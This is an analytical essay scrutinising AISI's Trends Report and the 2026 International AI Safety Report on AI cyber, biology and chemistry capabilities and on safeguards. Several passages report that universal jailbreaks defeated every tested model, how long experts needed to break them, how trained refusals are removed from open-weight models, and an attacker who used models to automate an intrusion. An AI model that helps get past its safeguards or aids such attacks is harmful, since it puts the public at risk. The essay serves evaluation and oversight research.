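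The expert-level milestone is still informative, because a flag is usually a random string that a model is very unlikely to guess. Unless the model found a loophole, it did something that AISI's reviewers thought would take a veteran. But one such success is weak evidence about how often the model would manage other expert tasks, so the apprentice-level trend is a better guide than the milestone to the pace of progress in 2025.

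### Choices behind the charts

AISI's lines follow the best score so far, so they don't show when a newer model scores lower than an earlier one. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version released in October, solved 90% of the technical non-expert tasks at least once in ten tries. OpenAI's o1, released in December, solved 79%. A best-so-far line would stay at 90%. That is appropriate for an attacker who can use either model, but it doesn't show that one of the most advanced models of the time brought no progress on these tasks.

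A line that tracks record scores also includes lucky ones. With ten tries at each of 25 tasks, chance alone can shift a model's average by about three percentage points. If AISI tests several models of equal ability, one of them will probably score above its true level, and the line will stay at that score until another model beats it. This could explain a small step in the line, but not a rise of 40 points.

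AISI averages a model's results over ten tries, but an attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked may need only one success. If a model has a 30% chance on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. Real attackers do not always get ten tries, since a failed attempt may alert the target, but they often do when they look for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer.

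Averaging also makes AISI's older results hard to compare with the new ones. The headline figure in the 2024 joint report was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 46% on 13 apprentice-level tasks. On the average that AISI used in December 2025, models had only just begun to pass 20% in late 2024, so comparing the 46% with the Trends Report's 50% understates the year's progress. The American institute published both measures for o1 on the public Cybench tasks. The model solved 45% of the tasks at least once, but only 34.5% of its attempts succeeded.

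AISI does not name the models because it wants to illustrate general progress, not compare companies. Readers therefore cannot check a score against other tests of the same model, or find out what the model costs and who can use it. The PDF does use different symbols for reasoning models and others. AISI has no fixed rule against naming models. It named them in 2024 and again in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, where the charts go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most useful missing detail for defenders was whether attackers could download any of the leading models. In July 2026, AISI disclosed that the most capable models in its cyber tests had always been closed. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

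Besides preventing misuse, keeping the tasks secret makes a high score better evidence of skill, because a model is less likely to have seen the tasks in training. But outsiders cannot judge whether a task labelled expert-level deserves the label. AISI has published Inspect Cyber, its framework for building and running such tests, so others can build similar tasks without seeing the originals.

Dating a model by its first release matters most when AISI tested a later version, because versions can differ greatly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the version AISI had tested a few weeks earlier. If older models improved as much after release, the true trend was noticeably steeper than the charts show. However, updates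 do not always help, and o1 did worse than its preview version on the flaws planted in Nginx.

### Where the eight months come from

The summary of the Trends Report states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". This refers to the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. A success rate could not keep doubling in this way, because it cannot exceed 100%. Although the summary says "areas", AISI calculated a doubling time from its own tests only for cyber. It cites outside research on similar trends in mathematics, programming and computer use. The UK government's press release is more precise and refers to the duration of some cyber tasks.

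AISI took its method from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The tester records which tasks a model solves and how long each would take an expert. Models usually succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so the tester can fit a falling curve of success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. The tester repeats this for the best models of each period, then fits an exponential curve to their horizons to find the doubling time.

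For this chart, AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take. If the experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would not change. If they overestimated long tasks by a larger proportion than short ones, progress would look faster than it was.

The 50% threshold has little effect on the estimated doubling time but a large effect on the horizon itself. AISI later reported that its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months at 80% reliability as well. But the horizon of "over an hour" in the Trends Report describes tasks that a model fails half the time, and the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 and slightly behind the best models at hacking, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

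AISI calls the eight-month doubling time an estimated upper bound, which means that models were improving at least that fast. This qualification appears next to the chart but not in the summary, where eight months looks like a central estimate.

The other numbers in the text do not lead directly to eight months. By AISI's account, the horizon was under ten minutes in early 2023 and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025. If the time between the two dates is *t* months and the horizon grows from *L*₀ to *L*₁, the doubling time is

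*t* / log₂(*L*₁/*L*₀).

If *t* is 28 months, *L*₀ is ten minutes and *L*₁ is 60 minutes, the horizon grew sixfold, which is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 11 months. This is the slowest pace that fits the text, because a starting value below ten minutes or a final value above 60 minutes would shorten the doubling time.

For the doubling time to be eight months over the same dates, the horizon must have doubled three and a half times, or grown by a factor of about 11. If it ended at exactly one hour, it must have started at about 5.3 minutes. If it started at three minutes, the doubling time would be six and a half months. AISI fitted a curve to several models instead of joining two points, so its estimate did not depend on a single starting value, but a few minutes' difference in the horizons of the oldest models can still change the result considerably.

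Readers cannot settle the matter from the chart, because its vertical axis is linear. The axis runs from zero to one hour and 45 minutes, so the gap between five and ten minutes takes up less than a twentieth of its height. A linear axis also makes the recent rise look very steep, as it would for any exponential curve. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space, the early values would be legible and readers could see whether the points fell on a straight line.

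Other estimates differ greatly depending on the tasks and dates chosen. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, with individual tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. It reports a doubling time of about five months, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. The models tested included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in the first half of 2025. The best models AISI tested from about that time had a horizon roughly ten times as long.

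The starting date can matter just as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. If progress has sped up, a single curve through the whole period will average slower and faster growth. AISI's curve starts early enough for this to be a problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

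The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt probably slowed the measured trend too. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the newest models' results the most because they are the most likely to solve those tasks. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Many of these models are newer than the ones in the Trends Report, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to that report's trend, but it supports AISI's description of eight months as an upper bound.

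### A better scaffold for the same model

AISI also tested how much a model's score depends on its scaffold, the software around the model. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. They changed the model's instructions, for example by adding material on known attack patterns, gave it better command-line access, and redesigned the agent to keep working on longer tasks. The average success rate rose by 9.8 percentage points with no change to the model itself.

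Between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, success on apprentice tasks rose by about two points a month. The new scaffold therefore raised success by about as much as five months of new models did. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it shows that attackers can get better results by improving the scaffold, without waiting for the next model.

The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with around 13% of the tokens that the older one needed. If the older scaffold used the full 2.5 million tokens, the new one used about 325,000. At a 25% success rate, an attacker needs four attempts on average to get one success with either scaffold, so at the same price per token, the cost of each success also falls to about 13% of what it was.

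AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that an attempt cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, even with a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit in the Trends Report. About 8% of the tasks in that study were solved only when AISI raised the limit from ten million tokens to 50 million. A better scaffold and a larger token budget are therefore separate ways to improve a model's results, and the December 2025 trend lines come from tests that made limited use of both.

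AISI's chart compares only two scaffolds on one model, which is weak evidence for the heading's claim that better scaffolding "consistently" improves cyber performance. AISI also reports the gain on a "development set" in the main text, but says in the caption that the team used a separate development set to tune the scaffold. If the team measured the gain on the same tasks it had used for tuning, some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

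Results from ordinary programming suggest that the effect extends beyond this experiment. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, AISI compared models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffolds built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when a good scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed by the time of the Trends Report. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, whether the test had become too easy, or whether developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

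### Three flags out of nine

The most reassuring result in the Trends Report came from the cyber range. The report's chart covers only the first three of the range's nine flags. AISI graded the first flag at technical non-expert level and the next two at apprentice level. Models had become better at capturing the first flag, but their success rates on the other two remained low.

Models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks in the narrow cyber suite but did much worse on apprentice-level flags in the range, where each flag takes a sequence of actions. Difficulty level therefore does not predict success rate across settings. However, the range has only two apprentice-level flags, so some of the gap could be due to those particular flags.

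AISI states in a heading that models struggle with challenges "that require success at multiple stages". But the chart shows how models did on each flag in isolation, so a failure on one flag does not count against a model on the next. It measures how difficult three stages are, not whether models can get through them in order, which is harder. If a model captured each of nine flags 80% of the time, and the results were independent, it would complete the whole attack only about 13% of the time.

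AISI gives neither results nor difficulty levels for the last six flags. If no model captured any of them, saying so would have strengthened the finding that models still struggled. Even one success would have been important news. Because the chart shows only the first third of the route, readers could not tell how close the models were to a full attack. The finding was soon out of date, as AISI had seen a model complete a different range from start to finish by April 2026.

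### A snapshot and its uses

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its Trends Report should not be read as a forecast, and the UK government adds in its press release that the report is not an assessment of real-world risk. AISI still considers it plausible that the trend will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks, in the coming years. In its blog post on the findings, it writes that the trends may not continue but that "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". The government said in its factsheet that it would use the findings to stay ahead of fast-changing risks.

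This position is reasonable, since officials cannot plan without some view of the future, but it relies on the doubling time more than the data justify. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years. If it doubles every 11 months, the slowest pace that fits AISI's text, it grows about four and a half times. The difference might not change a ministry's decision about whether to replace old software, but it could make a forecast of when models will complete a week-long attack wrong by a year or more.

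AISI lists several reasons why its tests may understate what models can do. It often cannot give a model further training, it does not use as much computing power as it could, and it does not always build a scaffold to suit the model. An attacker with an open-weight model can do all three. The government's factsheet nevertheless describes the Trends Report as a picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". The tests are much better evidence of what systems can do than of what they cannot, because a success shows that a model can do a task under the test conditions, while a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

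AISI's other main warning is that success in tests may not carry over to the real world. This does not cancel out the first warning, because a model could be capable of higher test scores than it has so far achieved and still be less effective against real targets than in tests. AISI has no estimate of the size of either effect.

The four charts show that models were rapidly gaining skills that an attacker could use. AISI points out that defenders can use the same skills, but none of the charts measures whether models can do the work that only defenders have to do, such as writing a working patch, spotting an intruder or helping an organisation recover.

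## Biology, chemistry and safeguards in the Trends Report

In AISI's biology and chemistry tests, the best models of late 2025 scored up to 60% higher than scientists with PhDs on general biology questions and almost 90% higher on questions about problems in the laboratory. Both figures are relative to the scientists' scores, so readers need those scores to work out the models' scores.

### Relative and absolute scores

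The biologists averaged 38%. The best model scored 60% higher, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6), which is 23 points above the experts, but it still missed almost 40% of the marks. The AI Security Institute puts the models of 2022 at 40% below the biologists' average, or about 23%. Models first outscored the biologists at the start of 2024.

The troubleshooting questions cover common difficulties in experimental work. The experts averaged 44% in biology, so the model's score, 90% higher, was about 84%. This is also the stronger result in absolute terms, with a lead of about 40 percentage points. The first model to beat the experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could.

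Relative scores make subjects harder to compare. The chemists averaged 48%, so a model that scored 61% on both general sets would appear 60% above the experts in biology but only 27% above in chemistry. AISI describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", but some of the gap could come from the chemists' higher baseline. The problem is worse on a set of questions with images, such as photographs of equipment, where the experts averaged 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks. On the third task, even a perfect score would be only 56% above the experts. Models first beat the experts on image questions in mid-2025.

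The expert baseline is uncertain. The caption of AISI's chart gives 38% for biology, but AISI's summary post gives the biologists' average on the same questions as 40–50%. If the true figure were 45%, a model that scored 61% would be 35% better than the experts instead of 60%. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes one way a baseline can come out too low. When AISI paid people a fixed rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some gave a brief wrong answer to a hard question to move on. The paper does not link this to the biologists in particular. AISI also tunes its prompts and tools to improve each model's performance, while the Trends Report does not say how long the experts had or whether they could search the web.

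An AI model marks the answers using guidance that experts wrote. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family of models, AISI typically asks experts to mark 50 of its answers as a check. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that agreement usually falls between 0.75 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough to trust a lead of 23 points, but not a lead of two or three points.

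### Written protocols

Planning an experiment is harder than answering a question about one. AISI therefore asks models to write protocols, and AI graders score each one out of ten for feasibility. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component and would fail. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them could work, but it does not report how many it tried or how many succeeded.

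The automatic scores can be generous. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a trial of the method in which models planned the genetic modification of petunias. The automatic graders judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of passing plans from all the models and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that a plan used a generic component where the rubric required a named one, and the experts applied the rubric more strictly than the graders did. A lower score does not always mean a fail. Pencharz and colleagues also found that the automatic scores correlated strongly with expert marks after several rounds of changes to the rubric and the grading instructions, but they had to repeat most of that work for each new task. AISI gives no agreement rate for the protocols in the Trends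 Report.

AISI lists models outperforming PhD-level experts at writing protocols as a milestone. The accompanying text gives the pass mark but no expert score on the same tasks. Pencharz and colleagues had named the lack of an expert baseline as a limitation a year earlier. The evidence that models can write feasible protocols is therefore stronger than the evidence that they write better ones than scientists do.

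Models did less well when they had to combine several steps. They could follow general instructions to find DNA sequences in online databases, but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. AISI suggests that AI could cut such design work from weeks to days, but gives no measured times.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

In AISI's uplift study on recovering a virus, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for novices who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, AISI does not publish either group's success rate, and without at least one of them readers cannot tell how large the benefit was.

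If *p* is the success rate with the internet alone and *R* is the odds ratio, the success rate with a model is

*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

The table applies this formula to three possible success rates for the internet group.

| Success with internet alone | Success with a model | Range from the confidence interval | Ratio of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 |
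| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is the same in all three cases, but their implications are very different. In the first, most novices fail even with a model's help, while in the last, half could already write a feasible protocol without it.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* uses the figure to say that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to succeed. That would be roughly right only if success with the internet alone were rare. If more than 21% of the internet group succeeded, a 4.7-fold rise would be impossible, because the resulting success rate would exceed 100%. The article also says that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the participants wrote protocols, and AISI's laboratory work checked whether selected protocols were feasible.

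### From the page to the laboratory

Novices also have to carry out the protocol. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no results for a comparison group. Using the model more may have helped, or more determined participants may have both used it more and worked harder.

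A separate randomised trial in the summer of 2025 produced much less impressive results. In a post for METR (2026), one of its researchers describes how the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, gave some of them models and the rest only the internet, and had them work in a laboratory for eight weeks. About 5% of the people with models (roughly four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without (roughly five). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that many experts had predicted a larger effect. It also describes signs of modest help, such as people with models finishing some tasks earlier or in fewer attempts.

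The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models might do better. It does not contradict AISI's result, because the two studies measured different things. Pencharz and colleagues had warned that written plans involve none of the trial and error of laboratory work, and that it was unclear whether scores on them would predict help in the laboratory. The Trends Report's evidence is strong on knowledge, fairly strong on planning and weak on whether novices can do the physical work.

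### Ten minutes and seven hours

The Trends Report measures protection mainly by how long an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards. In every system they have tested, AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

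AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, a 40-fold difference. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The comparison shows that developers can make a model much harder to misuse in this category. AISI links the progress to additional layers of protection, including real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. But two models are too few to establish a trend. There is no evidence that safeguards become about 40 times stronger every six months, a rate at which the next model would withstand an expert for roughly 290 hours. AISI does not say whether the same company made both models, so the gap may reflect different priorities at two companies as well as improvement over time.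 Elsewhere in the Trends Report, experts also needed very different amounts of time to get past the safeguards of two recent models from different companies.

The ratio also depends heavily on the ten minutes recorded for the first test, which was so quick because a publicly known weakness still worked. If the company had fixed that weakness and the expert had needed an hour to find another, the ratio would have been seven to one, even though most of the safeguards would have been the same.

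Expert hours measure the effort needed to find an attack, but each attack has to be found only once. Others may then be able to copy it until the developer repairs the weakness, so the time the developer takes to notice and repair it also matters. AISI gives no figures for this. It cautions that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

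Biological misuse is one of the best-defended categories of harmful request. On the same model, AISI needed much less time to defeat the safeguards against other kinds. The safeguards on open-weight models failed very quickly, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any extra monitoring. A different choice of models or requests could have made progress on safeguards look negligible.

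AISI also examined whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a weak correlation of about 0.31 in size. The attacks covered a range of harmful requests, so the result does not apply specifically to biology. Still, it is better evidence about safeguards in general than the two-model comparison, and it gives no reason to expect models to become safer simply because they become more capable. AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much work a company puts into it.

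### The government's emphasis

In its press release on the Trends Report, the UK government presented improving safeguards as the first finding. It acknowledged that every tested system remained vulnerable but described "huge strides", before turning to the rapid growth in capabilities. AISI's own summary starts with capabilities and covers cyber, chemistry and biology before safeguards. AISI's post on the five main findings puts safeguards third.

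The description of the 40-fold figure matters more than the order. According to the press release, the time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours "between model generations", which makes a comparison of two unnamed models sound like a general advance. The press release also omits that the requests concerned biological misuse. AISI states both limits in its caption, and its summary mentions "certain malicious request categories".

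The government was also less careful about novices when it wrote that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. AISI's statement that novices can succeed with a model's help does not show that they would have failed without one. The press release therefore overstates both the protection and the danger, although most of its numbers are accurate.

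AISI's leaders were also positive about safeguards. According to Transformer, Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told reporters that their improvement was "a really positive story" and added that many things were still worth monitoring. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), described rapid growth in capabilities "alongside improving safeguards" in *Our 2025 year in review*. He also reported that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. The companies can then repair these, but the number found shows how many weaknesses remained in the products of two of the better-defended companies.

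### Safeguard results from 2026

AISI has not published a second Trends Report, but in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This bears on the first report's safeguard results, because hours of expert effort are a less useful measure of safeguards if software can do some of the experts' work.

Safeguards against hacking requests seem to have become stronger. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours in the spring of 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. AISI had needed close to the same time, seven hours, for biological requests on the stronger of the two models it tested earlier, but in December 2025 it had described other categories as much easier to break. The comparison is loose because the models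 and requests differ. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

Other testers measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. The variation between models that AISI described in 2025 therefore remained. GPT-5.6 Sol also responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts, which matters because a model that refused everything would be useless to scientists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that scores on this test change from one day to the next as companies adjust their systems, so a single test of each model, like those behind the 40-fold figure, may soon be out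 of date.

For open-weight models, researchers have tried removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a study with AISI and the research group EleutherAI in which a filtered language model did not acquire the unwanted knowledge even after attempts to train it further. In the Trends Report, AISI called this early evidence and said it was unclear how well the technique would work in practice. In its October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, which work with biological data instead of ordinary language, AISI found that filtering was effective and selective, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

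Some developers of specialised biology tools limit misuse by publishing only part of the information needed to build them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, that checks whether general-purpose AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool's code private offers less protection. The December 2025 results on questions and protocols do not cover this risk, because an agent that rebuilds a specialised tool may give its user abilities that the agent itself lacks.

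### Defences outside the models

AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse but does not expect them to prevent all of it, because capabilities that only the most advanced models have today will become cheaper to develop, and others will release them without safeguards. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. Using external data on general capabilities, the Trends Report puts the gap between closed and open-source models at four to eight months, which is consistent with the Second Key Update's estimate of less than a year. This gives a rough idea of how long the buffer might last, although the gap in biology could be different.

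Like the Second Key Update, the Trends Report has no data on what defenders do with the delay. It doesn't cover patching, intruder detection, how soon health agencies would notice an unusual outbreak, how fast a vaccine could follow, or how reliably companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. AISI's biology scores could be relevant to some of this work, since a model that troubleshoots experiments well might also help vaccine developers. But AISI published measurements only of the help models give novices with protocols, and it would need separate ones to show whether models help health agencies test for disease faster.

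The government has since put £100 million into defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the money will support an independent non-profit laboratory that will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in computing power, model credits, access to advanced models and technical support. The announcement sets no targets for how much faster detection or vaccine development should become.

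## The International AI Safety Report of February 2026

The second full edition of the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). That was less than seven weeks after the Trends Report, but Bengio and colleagues used only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not include AISI's new trend lines.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. It could not establish whether AI had made attacks larger or more severe, and it described as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. In biology, models matched or beat experts on many tests, but it remained unclear how much this would help anyone make a weapon.

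### Evidence that attackers use AI

Most of the evidence comes from companies that caught someone misusing their products or attacking their customers. AI developers have described state-linked groups that used models to study disclosed vulnerabilities, evade detection and write hacking tools. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware, which less skilled criminals can use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to carry out an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The company estimated that the models automated 80–90% of the effort.

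Bengio and colleagues also looked at how four kinds of threat had changed between 2024 and 2025, and how much AI had contributed.

| Threat | Reported trend | Judgement of AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families up 92.7% | Limited, and likely secondary to other factors |
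| Development of attacks | Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Appears to have contributed, but likely secondary |

AI seems to contribute most to phishing, deepfakes and influence operations, which depend mainly on convincing text, images and video. It seems to contribute less to theft and attack development, which rely more on the hacking skills that capability evaluations measure. So although hacking scores had risen rapidly by late 2025, there was no clear corresponding rise in the attack statistics.

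Those statistics are weak. All eight sources on theft and attack development are companies that sell AI or security products. They see many attacks, but some of them profit from alarm about attacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that better detection can make attacks seem more frequent. In the key findings, they call it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale of attacks, but they later write that AI is contributing to increases in speed and scale. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because nothing in the table separates AI's effect from other causes.

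The edition's most concrete argument about attack and defence is that adoption of AI security products is slowed by the lack of a standard way to check their quality. Hospitals, power companies and other critical services need reliable tools, while attackers can use whatever works. This is a narrower version of the January 2025 argument about unequal access, and the edition again doesn't measure how far defenders lag behind. It does add a test of a defensive skill to its chart of cyber scores, which is analysing what malicious software did when it ran. The other three tests on the chart cover finding or exploiting flaws and solving capture-the-flag tasks.

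The scores also varied greatly with the difficulty of the test. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved no tasks in a professional one.

### Fifty-four planted flaws

The edition's key findings on cyberattacks wrongly attribute results from two contests to a single AI agent. They state that an agent in "one premier cyber competition" identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The two results come from contests held five months apart, with different tasks and different entrants, and no agent achieved both.

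The 77% comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, where seven teams entered programs that searched open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws DARPA had planted, and Axios also gave the 77% as their combined total. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research underlies one of the seven programs, describes it as a collective result too. But Bengio and colleagues credit it to "one AI system", as they did in the First Key Update.

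DARPA has since corrected the number of flaws planted in the final to 63, in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raises the share found to 86%. The 77% is therefore too low for the seven teams together, though still more than any single team found. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, an analysis of the contest's data and code, that the winning program did not work on a Java library containing seven flaws that other teams detected, and that only a rival found the flaw in a video decoder. The winner can therefore have found at most 46 of the 63, or 73%.

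The programs ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The programs had the source code and harnesses, small pieces of software that feed input into the code under test. To prove a flaw existed, a program had to submit an input that triggered it, for example by causing a crash. The software was real, but the organisers had written most of the flaws, inspired by old ones, so that models would not have seen them in training.

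The programs combined general-purpose language models with fuzzers, which feed software altered inputs until something breaks. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws, it found 34. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, mostly because of language models. Those 22 are better evidence of what AI adds than the 77%, which includes many flaws that older methods could find. In 15 of the 22 cases, the programs also had information on which recent code change to examine.

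The result has some value as a measure of offensive skill, because attackers also need to find flaws and can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. But an input that crashes a program does not usually give an attacker control of it, and the contest had no live network to break into or security staff to avoid. DARPA awarded three to six points for a patch and only one or two for proof of a flaw. Its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, in which teams wrote exploits against their opponents, would have matched the claim more closely.

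The contest also measured how well AI repairs the flaws it finds, which most evidence on attack and defence does not cover. The finalists patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found (80%) and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The edition's section on cyberattacks gives the discovery rate but not the repair rate, so a result from a defensive contest appears there mainly as evidence of what attackers could do.

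However, repair rates need careful checking. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents proof of each flaw and asked them to write patches. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 38% from one agent and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others introduced new bugs. Among five of the finalists, patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. A defender who relied on automatic tests alone could therefore believe a flaw was fixed when it was still exploitable.

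DARPA said it would release all seven programs as open-source software to help defenders. Attackers can download them too, and the average cost per task in the final was only about $152. The release probably helps whichever side adopts the programs faster, and the contest could not measure which side that would be.

### Twentieth out of 403

The top-5% finish comes from AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag contest that Palisade Research and the training platform Hack The Box ran in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered. The best AI agent solved 19 of the 20 tasks and came 20th. However, only 158 teams solved at least one task, and the agent was in the top 13% of those.

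The tasks covered cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. To make it easy for AI teams to take part, the organisers chose tasks that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They set the difficulty so that one of their earlier agents would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 tasks, far more than the organisers had expected.

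The agent's rank is less informative than its score, because teams that had solved the same number of tasks were ranked by speed. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes the winning agent, its developers paused it after three hours of a 48-hour contest, when it was in sixth place. It might have finished higher if they had let it continue.

A week later, the same agent entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with 62 tasks, about two-thirds of which required contact with other machines. It solved 20 tasks and came 859th out of 8,129 registered teams, and it was in roughly the top fifth of teams that solved at least one task. This is still a strong result for a program working alone, and it is a better guide to general hacking ability than the earlier result because the tasks were more varied and the organisers had not chosen them to suit AI.

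The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentions only the top-5% finish, not the 77%. Others repeated the combined version. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reported that an agent in DARPA's final had ranked among more than 400 mostly human teams, although every entrant in that final was an autonomous program. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* repeated the claim to security professionals and said it "should land heavily" with those responsible for application security. No agent achieved the result described, though security professionals have good reason to take AI-assisted bug hunting seriously.

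### Misuse ratings for biological tools

The 2026 edition cites a study of specialised AI tools for biology, such as models that design proteins. The study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Webster and colleagues produced the study, a risk index, for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the index, also belonged to the Safety Report's writing group.

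The percentages probably describe a small number of tools. The smallest whole numbers that give 61.5% are 8 and 13. If 13 tools make up 23% of the total, Webster and colleagues rated 56 or 57 leading tools, and rating one tool differently would change the 23% figure by almost two percentage points.

The rating combines what a tool can do with how easily people can get it. A developer could therefore lower a tool's rating by restricting access, without making the tool less capable. The 23% covers only leading tools at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising or how common such tools are in biology as a whole. The figure is best read as a judgement about which tools need attention. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

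These tools matter more if people without training can use them. People can now run some of them by talking to a general-purpose AI agent, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use. The tools' designs also often fail in the laboratory. The most advanced example of a working design is a heavily modified virus that researchers designed with a biological model, but it infects bacteria, not people.

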